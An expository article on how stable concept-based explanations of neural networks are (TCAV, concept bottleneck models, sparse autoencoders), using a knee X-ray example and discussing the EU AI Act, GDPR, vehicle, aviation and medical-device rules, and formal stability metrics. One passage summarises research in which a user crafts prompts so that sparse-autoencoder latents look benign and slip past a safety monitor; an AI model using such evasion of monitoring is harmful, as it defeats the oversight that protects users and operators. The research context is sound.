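# Stability of concept-based explanations of neural networks in high-stakes decisions

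## Concept explanations and the ways they can change

Concept-based explanations use familiar terms to describe what a neural network has computed. A network that classifies photographs of animals works on pixel values and long lists of intermediate numbers, which mean little to a reader. A concept-based explanation of the output "zebra" would mention stripes. The methods come from explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make such systems understandable, and researchers propose them especially for settings where someone must be accountable for a decision, such as medicine and automated driving. Explanations used in these settings have to be stable. If a second analysis of the same network, or an imperceptibly different copy of the same image, yields different reasons, nobody can tell which to rely on.

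A concept is a property that people can name and that an input may or may not have. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use nearly the same definition and distinguish a concept from a feature, which is one of the numbers a network uses to represent an input. The methods below get from features to concepts in different ways.

Knee X-rays are a common medical example. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses 36,369 observations from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which gathers data on people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. Each observation covers one knee of one patient at one visit. The task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity that runs from 0 to 4, or from 0 to 3 in this paper, which merges the two lowest levels. Radiologists judge the grade by particular findings, and ten of these serve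 as the concepts: bone spurs and sclerosis (an abnormal hardening of the bone), each on the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and of the shin bone, plus narrowing of the joint space on the inner side and on the outer side. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) calls these concepts instance-specific, meaning that two knees with the same grade can have different findings, so the grade alone does not determine the explanation.

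### Activations and concept representations

A neural network computes in layers. The first layer turns the pixel values of the X-ray into a new list of numbers, the next layer turns that list into another, and the last layer produces the output. The numbers that an intermediate layer produces for an input x are called activations, written a(x). A layer with m units gives m activations, so each X-ray corresponds to a point in a space of m dimensions.

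The activation of a single unit often doesn't correspond to anything people can name. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call a unit polysemantic when it activates in several unrelated contexts. One hypothesized cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has units by assigning them to overlapping directions in the activation space. An analyst who wants to refer to bone spurs therefore has to choose a direction, unit or set of units to represent them, which is called the concept representation. A concept explanation is a statement, based on such a representation, of which concepts the network detected or relied on for an output.

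Three kinds of concept representation matter here. Concept activation vectors are directions that an analyst fits to a finished network from examples of a concept. Concept bottleneck models are built with one unit per named concept. Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that break activations down into many units, which somebody names afterwards. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes concepts that correspond to a vector from concepts that correspond to a single neuron. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) instead classifies models by whether people supply labels for the concepts. This second distinction affects stability because a name fixed before training, such as a radiologist's "bone spur", stays the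 same even if the numbers that represent the concept change, whereas a name assigned afterwards can also change.

### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) and a method that uses it, Testing with CAVs (TCAV). The analyst collects images that show the concept, such as X-rays with clear bone spurs, and a set of random X-rays for contrast. These sets can be small, and some of the paper's experiments used 30 images from a search engine. The network maps each image to a point in the activation space of the chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the bone-spur points from the random ones with a flat boundary. The CAV, v, is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary that points to the bone-spur side.

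So far the CAV only locates the concept. Whether the concept matters for an output is a separate calculation. Let h(a) be the score that the rest of the network gives to the class "severe" when the layer's activations are a. The concept sensitivity is the rate at which this score changes when the activations of an X-ray move a tiny step ε along the CAV:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

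Here ∇h is the gradient, the list of rates at which the score rises with each activation. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A positive S(x) means a small move towards "bone spur" raises the score for "severe".

A layer with only two activations is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). For one severe X-ray the gradient is (2, −1), which gives 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. For another it is (1, −1), which gives −0.2. The TCAV score summarises a whole class, as the share of its inputs with positive sensitivity:

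TCAV score = (number of inputs x in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

If these two X-rays made up the class, the score would be 0.5. Only the sign of each sensitivity counts, so a score of 1 can come from a strong effect on every X-ray or from a barely measurable one.

Any set of images yields a CAV, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random images, and keep the concept only if a two-sided t-test rejects the hypothesis that the average TCAV score is 0.5. They argue that a meaningful concept should behave consistently across the runs. But the test only assesses the average, and over 500 runs an average of 0.6 can differ significantly from 0.5 even if many individual scores are below 0.5. An analyst who fits a single CAV might get one of those scores.

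### Concept bottleneck models

A network trained only to predict grades may have no clean direction for bone spurs at all. Koh and colleagues get round this by making the concepts part of the network. Their concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the form

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g maps the X-ray to ten numbers, one per finding, and f maps the ten numbers to a grade. The X-ray affects the grade only through those ten numbers. To convert an ordinary network, a developer resizes one layer to ten units and adds a term to the training objective that penalises each unit for departing from the radiologist's value for its finding. Training therefore needs X-rays with the findings marked on them, but the finished model does not.

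The ten outputs of g come with the prediction and serve as its explanation, and users can edit them as well as read them. A radiologist who decides that an apparent bone spur is an artefact of the image can overwrite that value and recompute the grade, which Koh and colleagues call an intervention. Because an intervention changes a number inside the model, it shows how the prediction depends on that number, but not what would happen to the patient if the spur were absent.

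Developers can train the two parts in different ways. In sequential training, g learns to match the findings without regard to the grade, and f then learns to predict the grade from g's outputs, errors included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising, over the training X-rays i and the findings j,

Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

L_Y measures the error in the grade y, L_C measures the error in a finding c, and λ sets the weight given to errors in the findings. As λ goes to 0, that weight vanishes and the model becomes an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues view sequential training as the opposite limit, with λ going to infinity. They also describe an independent variant, in which f is trained on the radiologists' own values and receives g's predictions only when the model is in use.

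The choice affects what a concept value contains. Under joint training, the error in the grade feeds back into g, so the unit named "bone spur" can come to encode anything that helps predict the grade, even if it is unrelated to bone spurs. Sinha and Zhang discuss this as concept leakage. A larger λ limits it. For the knee task, Koh and colleagues set λ to 1, as do the experiments in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, which cautions that results depend heavily on this setting.

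### Sparse autoencoders

CAVs and CBMs both require somebody to specify the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not, and Peng and colleagues see its main value in finding concepts that nobody had thought to ask about. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first, which stays as it was. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues an encoder turns activations a into a list of latents z, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

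z = ReLU(Ma + b),  â = Mᵀz

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each row of the matrix M is a direction in activation space, and the decoder adds these directions together, each in proportion to its latent.

There are usually more latents than activations, so reconstruction alone would do little to constrain the solution. The constraint comes from sparsity, the requirement that only a few latents be active for any one input. Cunningham and colleagues minimise ‖a − â‖² + α‖z‖₁, where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises the sum of the latents' absolute values, with weight α. Another common design, TopK, keeps the K largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. The intuition, according to Peng and colleagues, is that a whole dataset may span a great many concepts, while a single sentence or image contains very few.

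This objective doesn't refer to bone spurs or any other concept, so the labels have to come from a further step. Cunningham and colleagues give a language model texts on which a latent is active. The model describes what the texts share, then uses that description to predict how active the latent will be on other texts. The correlation between predicted and actual values is the latent's interpretability score. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) do something similar for CT and MRI images in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. From the twenty images that activate a latent most, they pick five that differ as much as possible from one another. A vision-language model describes these five images using data such as the body region and the patient's demographics. A separate run of the same model then tries to pick that description from five candidates.

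*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) treats any such description as a hypothesis about how the latent behaves. In the knee case, a latent might be most active on X-rays with large bone spurs and so get the label "bone spur". If those X-rays also came from the oldest patients, "advanced age" would fit them equally well. Testing the latent on X-rays of old patients without spurs could decide between the two labels. An inactive latent also does not prove that the concept is missing, because the concept can be split across several latents, or a more specialised latent can absorb part of it.

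### Four sources of change

The random seed is the least visible source of change. These procedures draw pseudo-random numbers at several points, and the seed determines the draws. When a CAV is fitted, the seed can determine the classifier's starting weights and which random X-rays serve as contrast. In an SAE, it determines the starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that training from different starting weights can produce different dictionaries of directions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how likely each latent is to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. A finished CBM has no random step, so g ordinarily returns the same ten numbers for the same file. The seed matters only when a developer trains the network.

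The explanation also depends on the example images. Two radiologists asked for X-rays with bone spurs might choose different ones, one mostly advanced cases and the other mostly early ones, and the boundary between "spur" and "random" would tilt accordingly. A modest tilt can be enough to change the explanation, even though the network stays the same. If the CAV in the two-activation example moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), a turn of about 16 degrees, the sensitivities of the two X-rays go from 0.4 and −0.2 to 1.0 and 0.2, and the TCAV score rises from 0.5 to 1.

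The contrast images are also part of the definition. Kim and colleagues describe relative CAVs, for which the analyst replaces the random images with examples of a related concept. A direction that separates bone spurs from sclerosis captures a narrower distinction than one that separates bone spurs from X-rays in general, so the two should differ. A difference counts against stability only when both sets of examples are fair samples of the same concept with the same contrast. For SAEs, the corresponding choices are the training data and the images used for labelling.

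The explanation can also change because the input changes. The patient may shift slightly between two exposures, the scanner may add noise, or somebody may apply an adversarial perturbation, a small change designed to alter the output or the explanation. Even if the CAV stays the same, the explanation can change, because sensitivity also depends on the gradient at that particular X-ray. Mikriukov and colleagues distinguish the stability of concept retrieval, meaning whether repeated analyses find the same vector, from the stability of concept attribution, meaning whether the sensitivity remains stable when the gradient is unsteady.

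In a CBM, the findings can change without changing the grade for a simpler reason. The function f combines ten numbers into one, so many combinations give the same grade. If f averaged the values for bone spurs and narrowing, the pairs (2, 2) and (1, 3) would both give a grade of 2. A small change to the image that moved g's output from (2, 2) to (1, 3) would then change the explanation but not the prediction.

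Finally, retraining replaces the network. A vendor might train the same architecture again on the same X-rays and reach the same accuracy with different weights. The product would look unchanged to the hospital, but the analyst would have to fit new CAVs and a new SAE because the old ones were fitted to the old network's activations. The new network may also rely on narrowing where the old one relied on spurs, in which case the explanation should change.

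Analysts also choose settings such as the layer and the number of latents. Results may legitimately differ when these settings differ, so a stability test has to keep them constant.

### What stability does not establish

Repeat stability is agreement between concept representations when the analyst repeats the analysis on the same network. Input stability is agreement between concept explanations for inputs that differ only slightly or in irrelevant ways. Suppose a hospital's network grades a knee X-ray as severe. If an analyst refits the CAV for bone spurs with a new seed and gets a very different direction, repeat stability has failed, though neither the X-ray nor the network has changed. If the hospital instead uses a CBM, and the value for bone spurs drops from high to near zero when a technician shifts the image by a few pixels, input stability has failed. If the grade stays at "severe"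 after the shift, the network shows prediction robustness for that shift, and an analyst who checked only the grade would miss the problem.

Accuracy is agreement with the right answer, and a CBM has two kinds: task accuracy for the grade and concept accuracy for the findings. If an X-ray shows no bone spur but the model reports one on every shifted copy, the model has perfect input stability and is wrong each time. The labels used as the right answer can also be wrong. In the knee data, two radiologists read the grade and the joint space, with a procedure for resolving certain disagreements, but a single radiologist read each of the other findings. Nobody assessed those other findings in participants who never reached grade 2 in either knee, but the dataset Koh and colleagues used records them as absent.

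Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network relied on. A linear classifier might recover joint-space narrowing from the activations correctly, and in the same way on every run, while the network bases the grade on something else, perhaps a marker that one clinic places on X-rays of its sickest patients. Koh and colleagues point out that being able to read a concept from a finished network with a classifier does not show that the concept affects the prediction. In a CBM, the grade depends on the ten values by construction, but if leakage has filled the "bone spur" value with other information, it is still false to say that the network relied on a bone spur. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that an SAE latent's recurrence across runs does not by itself validate its meaning.

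A faithful explanation can also be unstable. If a shift of a few pixels makes the network base its grade on narrowing instead of spurs, an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong in one of the two cases. The network itself is then unstable, and smoothing the explanation would only hide this.

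## Why accountability needs stable explanations, and what laws and standards require

The harm from an unstable explanation depends on who uses it and for what. Someone who disputes a decision needs the reason given for it to be the same next month. An operator monitoring a running system mostly needs the explanation to stay the same when the image shifts slightly. The law covers some of these uses better than others and rarely mentions stability by name.

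### Contesting, auditing, debugging and overseeing

Suppose a public authority uses the knee network to help decide who receives a disability benefit. The network grades an applicant's X-ray as mild, and the authority turns her down, explaining that the joint space shows no narrowing. She pays a radiologist, who measures clear narrowing. If the authority then repeats the analysis with a new seed and the explanation changes to "no bone spurs", she has evidence against a reason the authority no longer gives. She could get a second opinion on bone spurs too, but the explanation might change again.

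BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium) says in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a manual for businesses, that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. An explanation cannot serve these purposes if it changes between the decision letter and the hearing.

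An auditor has a narrower question: did the network use something it must not use, such as a clinic's marker on the X-ray? Say the auditor fits a CAV for the marker, and the analysis detects its influence in 60% of runs and misses it in the other 40%. An auditor who runs it once clears the network with probability 0.4. A provider that runs the analysis itself and shows only the best result does much better. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs looks clean is

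1 − 0.6ⁿ

which is already 92% for n = 5. Averaging over many runs protects an honest auditor, but it does nothing about a provider that reports one run of its own choosing. And averaging assumes that the runs concern the same thing. Mikriukov and colleagues warn that unstable retrieval can give one concept representations with different meanings, in which case two results labelled "marker" may not be comparable at all.

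Engineers use explanations to find out why a system failed. Mikriukov and colleagues, most of them at the car-parts supplier Continental, study how to explain why a detector missed a pedestrian. A detector proposes many boxes and then discards those with low confidence or too much overlap, so a missed pedestrian leaves no final detection to explain. They go back to the discarded boxes and pick the one that best matches the box marking the pedestrian's actual position. They measure the match by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. They can then calculate concept sensitivities for the chosen box.

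Suppose an analysis suggests that a network responds weakly to "pedestrian head". The engineer might collect pictures of people in hoods and helmets and retrain the network. If a second run of the analysis would have pointed to legs instead, those may be the wrong pictures. After retraining, a difference between the old and new analyses is meaningful only if it is larger than the difference between two analyses of the old network. The engineer therefore needs to measure how stable the analysis is across repeated runs, even where stability is poor.

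In daily operation nobody refits a CAV or retrains an SAE, so the concern becomes input stability. If the value for bone spurs drops sharply after an image shifts by a few pixels, a radiologist may override a correct grade or stop looking at the concept values, though user studies are needed to show how people actually react. With language models, someone may also try to make the explanation wrong. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a user who crafts a prompt so that the latents look benign and the request gets past a safety system that monitors them. They also point out that if unrelated prompts can produce similar latents, it is hard to label any latent precisely.

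### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices, vehicles and aircraft.

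Article 13, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links explanation techniques to particular points of the article, including the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The article qualifies that point with "where applicable", so a provider may be able to comply without offering concept explanations at all. If a provider does offer them, the requirement for correct instructions implicitly covers stability, because instructions that present an explanation as dependable are hardly correct if a new seed would change it. But the provider could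 presumably correct the instructions by disclosing the instability, without removing it.

Article 14, on human oversight, addresses the operator's problem more directly. The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and must stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. An interpretation tool that fails when the image shifts slightly makes correct interpretation harder, so this article also implies a need for some stability, but it doesn't specify how much or how to test for it.

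The only express demand for consistency is in Article 15. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Explanations are not among those respects. *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also lists information for transparent use and robustness as separate requirements. One could argue that the demand for consistency covers a CBM's explanations, because its ten findings are themselves outputs of the system and a radiologist reads them that way. The argument is much weaker for a CAV that an analyst fits afterwards. Article 15 also calls for measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err. An attack that changed the findings but not the grade might not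 count as an error of the model.

None of these three articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the part of the Act that contains them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I. Some of those products may also face fewer requirements. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws that already offer equivalent protection can take precedence over Articles 9 to 15. These may include the laws on medical devices.

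The Omnibus gives late standards as one reason for the delay. These standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have split their draft framework for trustworthy AI into prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN 18229-2, which covers accuracy and robustness. Explanations fall under the first part and perturbation tests under the second, so a test that perturbs the input and then inspects the explanation does not clearly belong in either, although the drafters could still add a place for it.

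### The right to an explanation after a decision

Under the current text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect adverse to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is part of a product, so a patient whose hospital uses the knee network as a medical device would usually need another legal basis for an explanation. The benefit applicant has a better claim, because Annex III includes decisions on public assistance.

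The Omnibus left the application date of Article 86 unchanged. It changed the dates of Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, and of a few other provisions, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date of application, 2 August 2026, did not change, except for provisions with their own dates. The right in Article 86 therefore already exists formally.

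It is much less clear whether people can rely on the Article 86 right to an explanation before December 2027. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Under Article 111(2), which the Omnibus also amended, if a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that has used the same credit-scoring system since 2026 could therefore argue in 2028 that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Even a deployer that accepts the duty now cannot yet use Article 13 to get the necessary information from its provider.

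An older right, in Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), fills part of this gap. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, at least where the decision is based solely on automated processing and affects them significantly. Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be solely automated, but it applies only where EU law does not already provide the right. In an opinion piece, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that the newer right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it.

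The EU Court of Justice strengthened the GDPR right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must give the contested information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

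The words "actually applied" matter most for stability because they refer to a single past event. If two runs give incompatible accounts of the same refusal, at least one does not describe what the company applied. If the accounts are compatible because each run picked up one of two real factors, each is incomplete. By requiring a faithful explanation, the judgment therefore also implies repeat stability. It gives less support to input stability, since two nearly identical applicants can truthfully receive different reasons if the system treated them differently.

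The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. This suits credit scores, because anyone with access to the calculation can rerun it with a higher income and check the effect. It is harder to apply to an X-ray, which has no entry for "bone spur" to raise or lower, and an intervention in a CBM does not change the patient's data.

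### Cars, aircraft and medical devices

The European Union regulates AI in vehicles and aircraft through sectoral laws, so Articles 13 to 15 do not apply to it directly. Those laws are to adopt corresponding requirements. Until then, the more concrete requirements come from technical standards and regulators' guidance.

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, is the main standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Mikriukov and colleagues read it as recommending manual inspectability and cite this as a reason for concept analysis. The standard was written for conventional software, where an inspector reads requirements, designs and code. Source code stays the same between readings, so if concept analysis is to replace that inspection, it needs to give similarly consistent results when repeated.

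The standard's rules on software tools, in Part 8, give a more specific reason to require stability. Manufacturers must consider whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related system or fail to detect one, and how likely they are to notice. If a malfunction could do harm unnoticed, they need evidence that the tool is fit for use. A program that extracts concepts from a pedestrian detector to verify the detector's safety would plausibly need such evidence, which would be hard to produce if the program's results changed with the random seed. ISO 26262 thus implies a need for repeat stability, but only for explanations that a manufacturer relies on in its safety work.

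ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, directly addresses AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers the risk of unsafe vehicle behaviour arising from errors and insufficient outputs of AI elements, so its emphasis is on what the detector outputs. As with ISO 26262, the stability of an explanation matters if the manufacturer's safety argument depends on it.

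The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explicitly addresses stability in the second issue of its concept paper on machine-learning applications (March 2024), which is guidance and not law. EASA asks applicants to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, meaning how much the resulting model changes when the training data change, and to verify that the trained model is stable and robust. Separate explainability objectives include making explanations clear to the user and helping the user judge whether an output is appropriate. The stability objectives apply to the model, so the guidance supports stable explanations only indirectly. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications, and the Omnibus now obliges the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account in a wider range of aviation rules.

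In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The draft warns that explanation tools can mislead users unless manufacturers design and validate them well for those users, and it recommends appropriate testing. Of the documents on cars, aircraft and medical devices, it perhaps addresses explanations most directly. However, it isn't binding, and it lets manufacturers choose the test. A manufacturer could study whether doctors understand the display without checking whether the explanation changes when an image shifts by a pixel.

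Another FDA guidance document, final since December 2024, lets manufacturers agree with the agency in advance on a plan for future changes, so they can retrain a device without a new submission each time. If the plan requires checks only of diagnostic accuracy, a retrained knee network could pass even if it reports different findings from before on the same X-rays, and the radiologists using it might find out only if they notice the change themselves.

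### When provider and recipient have opposed interests

All of this assumes that a stable explanation would be useful to the person who receives it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Li and colleagues, who borrow their terms, describe an adversarial context as one in which the party explaining the model has goals that conflict with the recipient's. A lender explaining why it refused a loan is in that position, unlike a developer debugging her own network.

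Bordt and colleagues studied methods that explain an individual output after the fact, mostly in terms of input features. The explanations these methods give depend on choices such as the algorithm, its settings and the data used for comparison. A complex model usually has no agreed correct explanation to check them against, so a lender can choose the one that suits it without saying anything demonstrably false. Concept explanations allow at least as much freedom, since the analyst also picks the example images and the layer.

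One response is for a regulator to fix the images, the layer and the number of runs in advance and require the provider to report every result. In the auditor's example, the provider could then no longer search for a clean run. The full set of results would also show how much they vary, which a single explanation conceals. The strongest practical reason to demand repeat stability in an adversarial setting is that providers have fewer different results to choose from when the results depend less on arbitrary choices.

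However, a provider that knows the fixed protocol could train its network to look harmless under it, and the resulting explanation could be perfectly stable. A fixed protocol also does not help in the situation that worries Li and colleagues, where the operator is honest but the person who writes the input is the opponent. That situation requires input stability against deliberate attack. Finally, an individual applicant cannot run any protocol without access to the model. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* partly addresses this lack of access by bringing in an authority or court that can see what the company withholds.

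Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner with enough access to check an explanation can often test the model directly, so it is unclear why the examiner needs the explanation.

### Testing outcomes or building interpretable models instead

Medicine has long worked without complete explanations. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it works, and argues that demonstrated accuracy and reliability should count for more than explainability. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reaches a similar view for individual decisions and recommends rigorous validation, including on data from other institutions.

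An auditor who suspects that the network relies on a clinic's marker can test this directly by removing the marker from a set of X-rays and checking whether the grades change. This test doesn't depend on a concept activation vector, and it measures the effect on the decision itself. But someone has to suspect the marker first. A concept explanation can raise that suspicion even if it is fairly unstable, since a false lead leads only to one more test. Missing a real lead is more serious, but running the explanation method several times reduces that risk. An explanation can therefore be much less stable when it only suggests what to test than when it serves as the evidence.

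Outcome tests help the applicant less. She can't learn from evidence that the network is right for 95% of patients whether she is among the other 5%, or what she would have to show. A human review of the X-ray might help her more than any explanation of the network, and the case for a concept explanation is weaker where such a review is available. The law still gives her a right to know the main elements of the decision, which an accuracy figure doesn't include.

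*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) proposes a way to avoid the problem. It argues that an explanation made afterwards cannot match the original model completely, or it would be the same model, and that interpretable models are often just as accurate. One of its examples predicts rearrest from a few rules about age, sex and prior offences, about as accurately as a widely used proprietary tool. Such a list gives the same reason each time it is applied to the same person's data. A small change can still alter the reason, since a birthday may move someone from one rule to another, but anyone can see the age limit and dispute it.

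A short list of rules like Rudin's seems hard to improve on when the data has only a few columns, and an authority that could use such a model would need a good reason not to. Images are harder because no short list of rules operates on pixels. The CBM is the nearest equivalent among the methods here. Its step from findings to grade can be as readable as Rudin's rules, but an ordinary neural network still produces the findings, and the design does not guarantee their input stability.

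## Formal criteria for a stable explanation

To check, let alone guarantee, that a CBM's findings are stable, a developer needs a quantitative definition of stability. Researchers have proposed several, mostly for feature attributions, which score each pixel or other input feature for its influence on the output. The formulas also work fairly well for concept explanations, because these are also lists of numbers that depend on the input. Let e(x) be the list for input x, such as the findings of the knee CBM or the sensitivities S(x) for several CAVs.

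One small example illustrates all the criteria. Take an X-ray of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and suppose that noise changes every pixel by 0.001, which nobody would see. The distance between the two images, ‖x − x′‖, is the square root of the summed squared differences, √(10,000 × 0.001²) = 0.1. The explanation's scores for bone spurs and joint-space narrowing change from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.6), a distance of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, which is five times the distance between the images.

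### How far the explanation moves when the input moves

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should have similar explanations. They measure this by searching the inputs within a distance ε of x for the largest ratio:

L̂(x) = max [ ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ ],  over x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

L̂(x) estimates the local Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L such that, near x, the explanation never moves more than L times as far as the input. In the example pair, the explanation moves 5 times as far as the input, so L̂(x) is at least 5. The search covers only inputs near x because nobody expects a healthy knee and a diseased one to share an explanation. In one test, a classifier gave a photograph of a bull mastiff and a nearly indistinguishable copy almost the same probability for that breed (0.7308 and 0.7307), yet the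 maps of influential pixels looked very different.

The maximum is hard to find because many explanation methods provide no gradient to guide the search. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose each new point. They allowed 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for the slowest methods. Because this search can miss the worst x′, a high result proves instability but a low one doesn't prove stability. For categorical data, where tiny steps are meaningless, they compared each case with its neighbours in the test set. This is easy to compute but covers only the cases in that set.

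They also say no single value is right for every purpose, and they use the ratio only to compare methods. Even these comparisons need care because the ratio depends on the units. If software records brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same two X-rays are 25.5 apart and the ratio drops from 5 to about 0.02.

A ratio can also exaggerate trivial changes. If the input moves by 0.001 and the explanation by 0.01, the ratio is 10, twice as bad as in the example, although no radiologist would care about a change of 0.01. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, instead measure the largest total change within a radius r, which they call max-sensitivity:

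SENS_MAX(x, r) = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖,  over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

With r = 0.1, the example gives a value of at least 0.5. A limit on the Lipschitz ratio also limits max-sensitivity. If the ratio never exceeds 5 within the radius, the explanation can't change by more than 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. But a limit on max-sensitivity doesn't limit the ratio. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its gradient can jump from one piece to the next, so an explanation that uses the gradient, as TCAV does, can change abruptly over an arbitrarily short distance. The ratio then has no upper limit, but max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores do. Yeh and colleagues estimate max-sensitivity from random samples, which may miss a rare direction that an attacker would look for.

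Neither formula includes the network's output. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the predicted class must stay the same. The method searches for the perturbation that changes the set of reported concepts the most, within a limit on how much any pixel may change. A concept is reported if its score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the perturbation in the example adds narrowing to the reported concepts and removes none. This measure is close to what a radiologist reads on the screen, but it counts a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 as a change and not a fall from 0.99 to 0.51.

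The more recent *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines decision function sensitivity as the average distance between a CBM's concept outputs before and after a perturbation. The researchers create their test images with a generator that has its own internal list of concepts, and they also count how many of those concepts change state. Together, the two numbers give some idea of whether the CBM's outputs changed because the image did. Averages can hide rare failures, though. If the concept outputs for 99 X-rays stay the same and those for one change by 0.5, the average is 0.005.

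### Weights that change no faster than the concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, build a stability condition into the model. In its simplest form, their network computes

f(x) = θ₁(x)c₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)cₖ(x)

where cᵢ(x) is the score of concept i and θᵢ(x) is the weight the network gives it for this particular input. The explanation consists of both lists. With fixed weights this would be an ordinary linear model of the concepts. Weights that vary make it far more flexible, but if they vary too quickly, the weights for one X-ray reveal nothing about how the network would treat a slightly different one. So for every input x₀ there must be a neighbourhood and a number L such that

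‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖c(x) − c(x₀)‖

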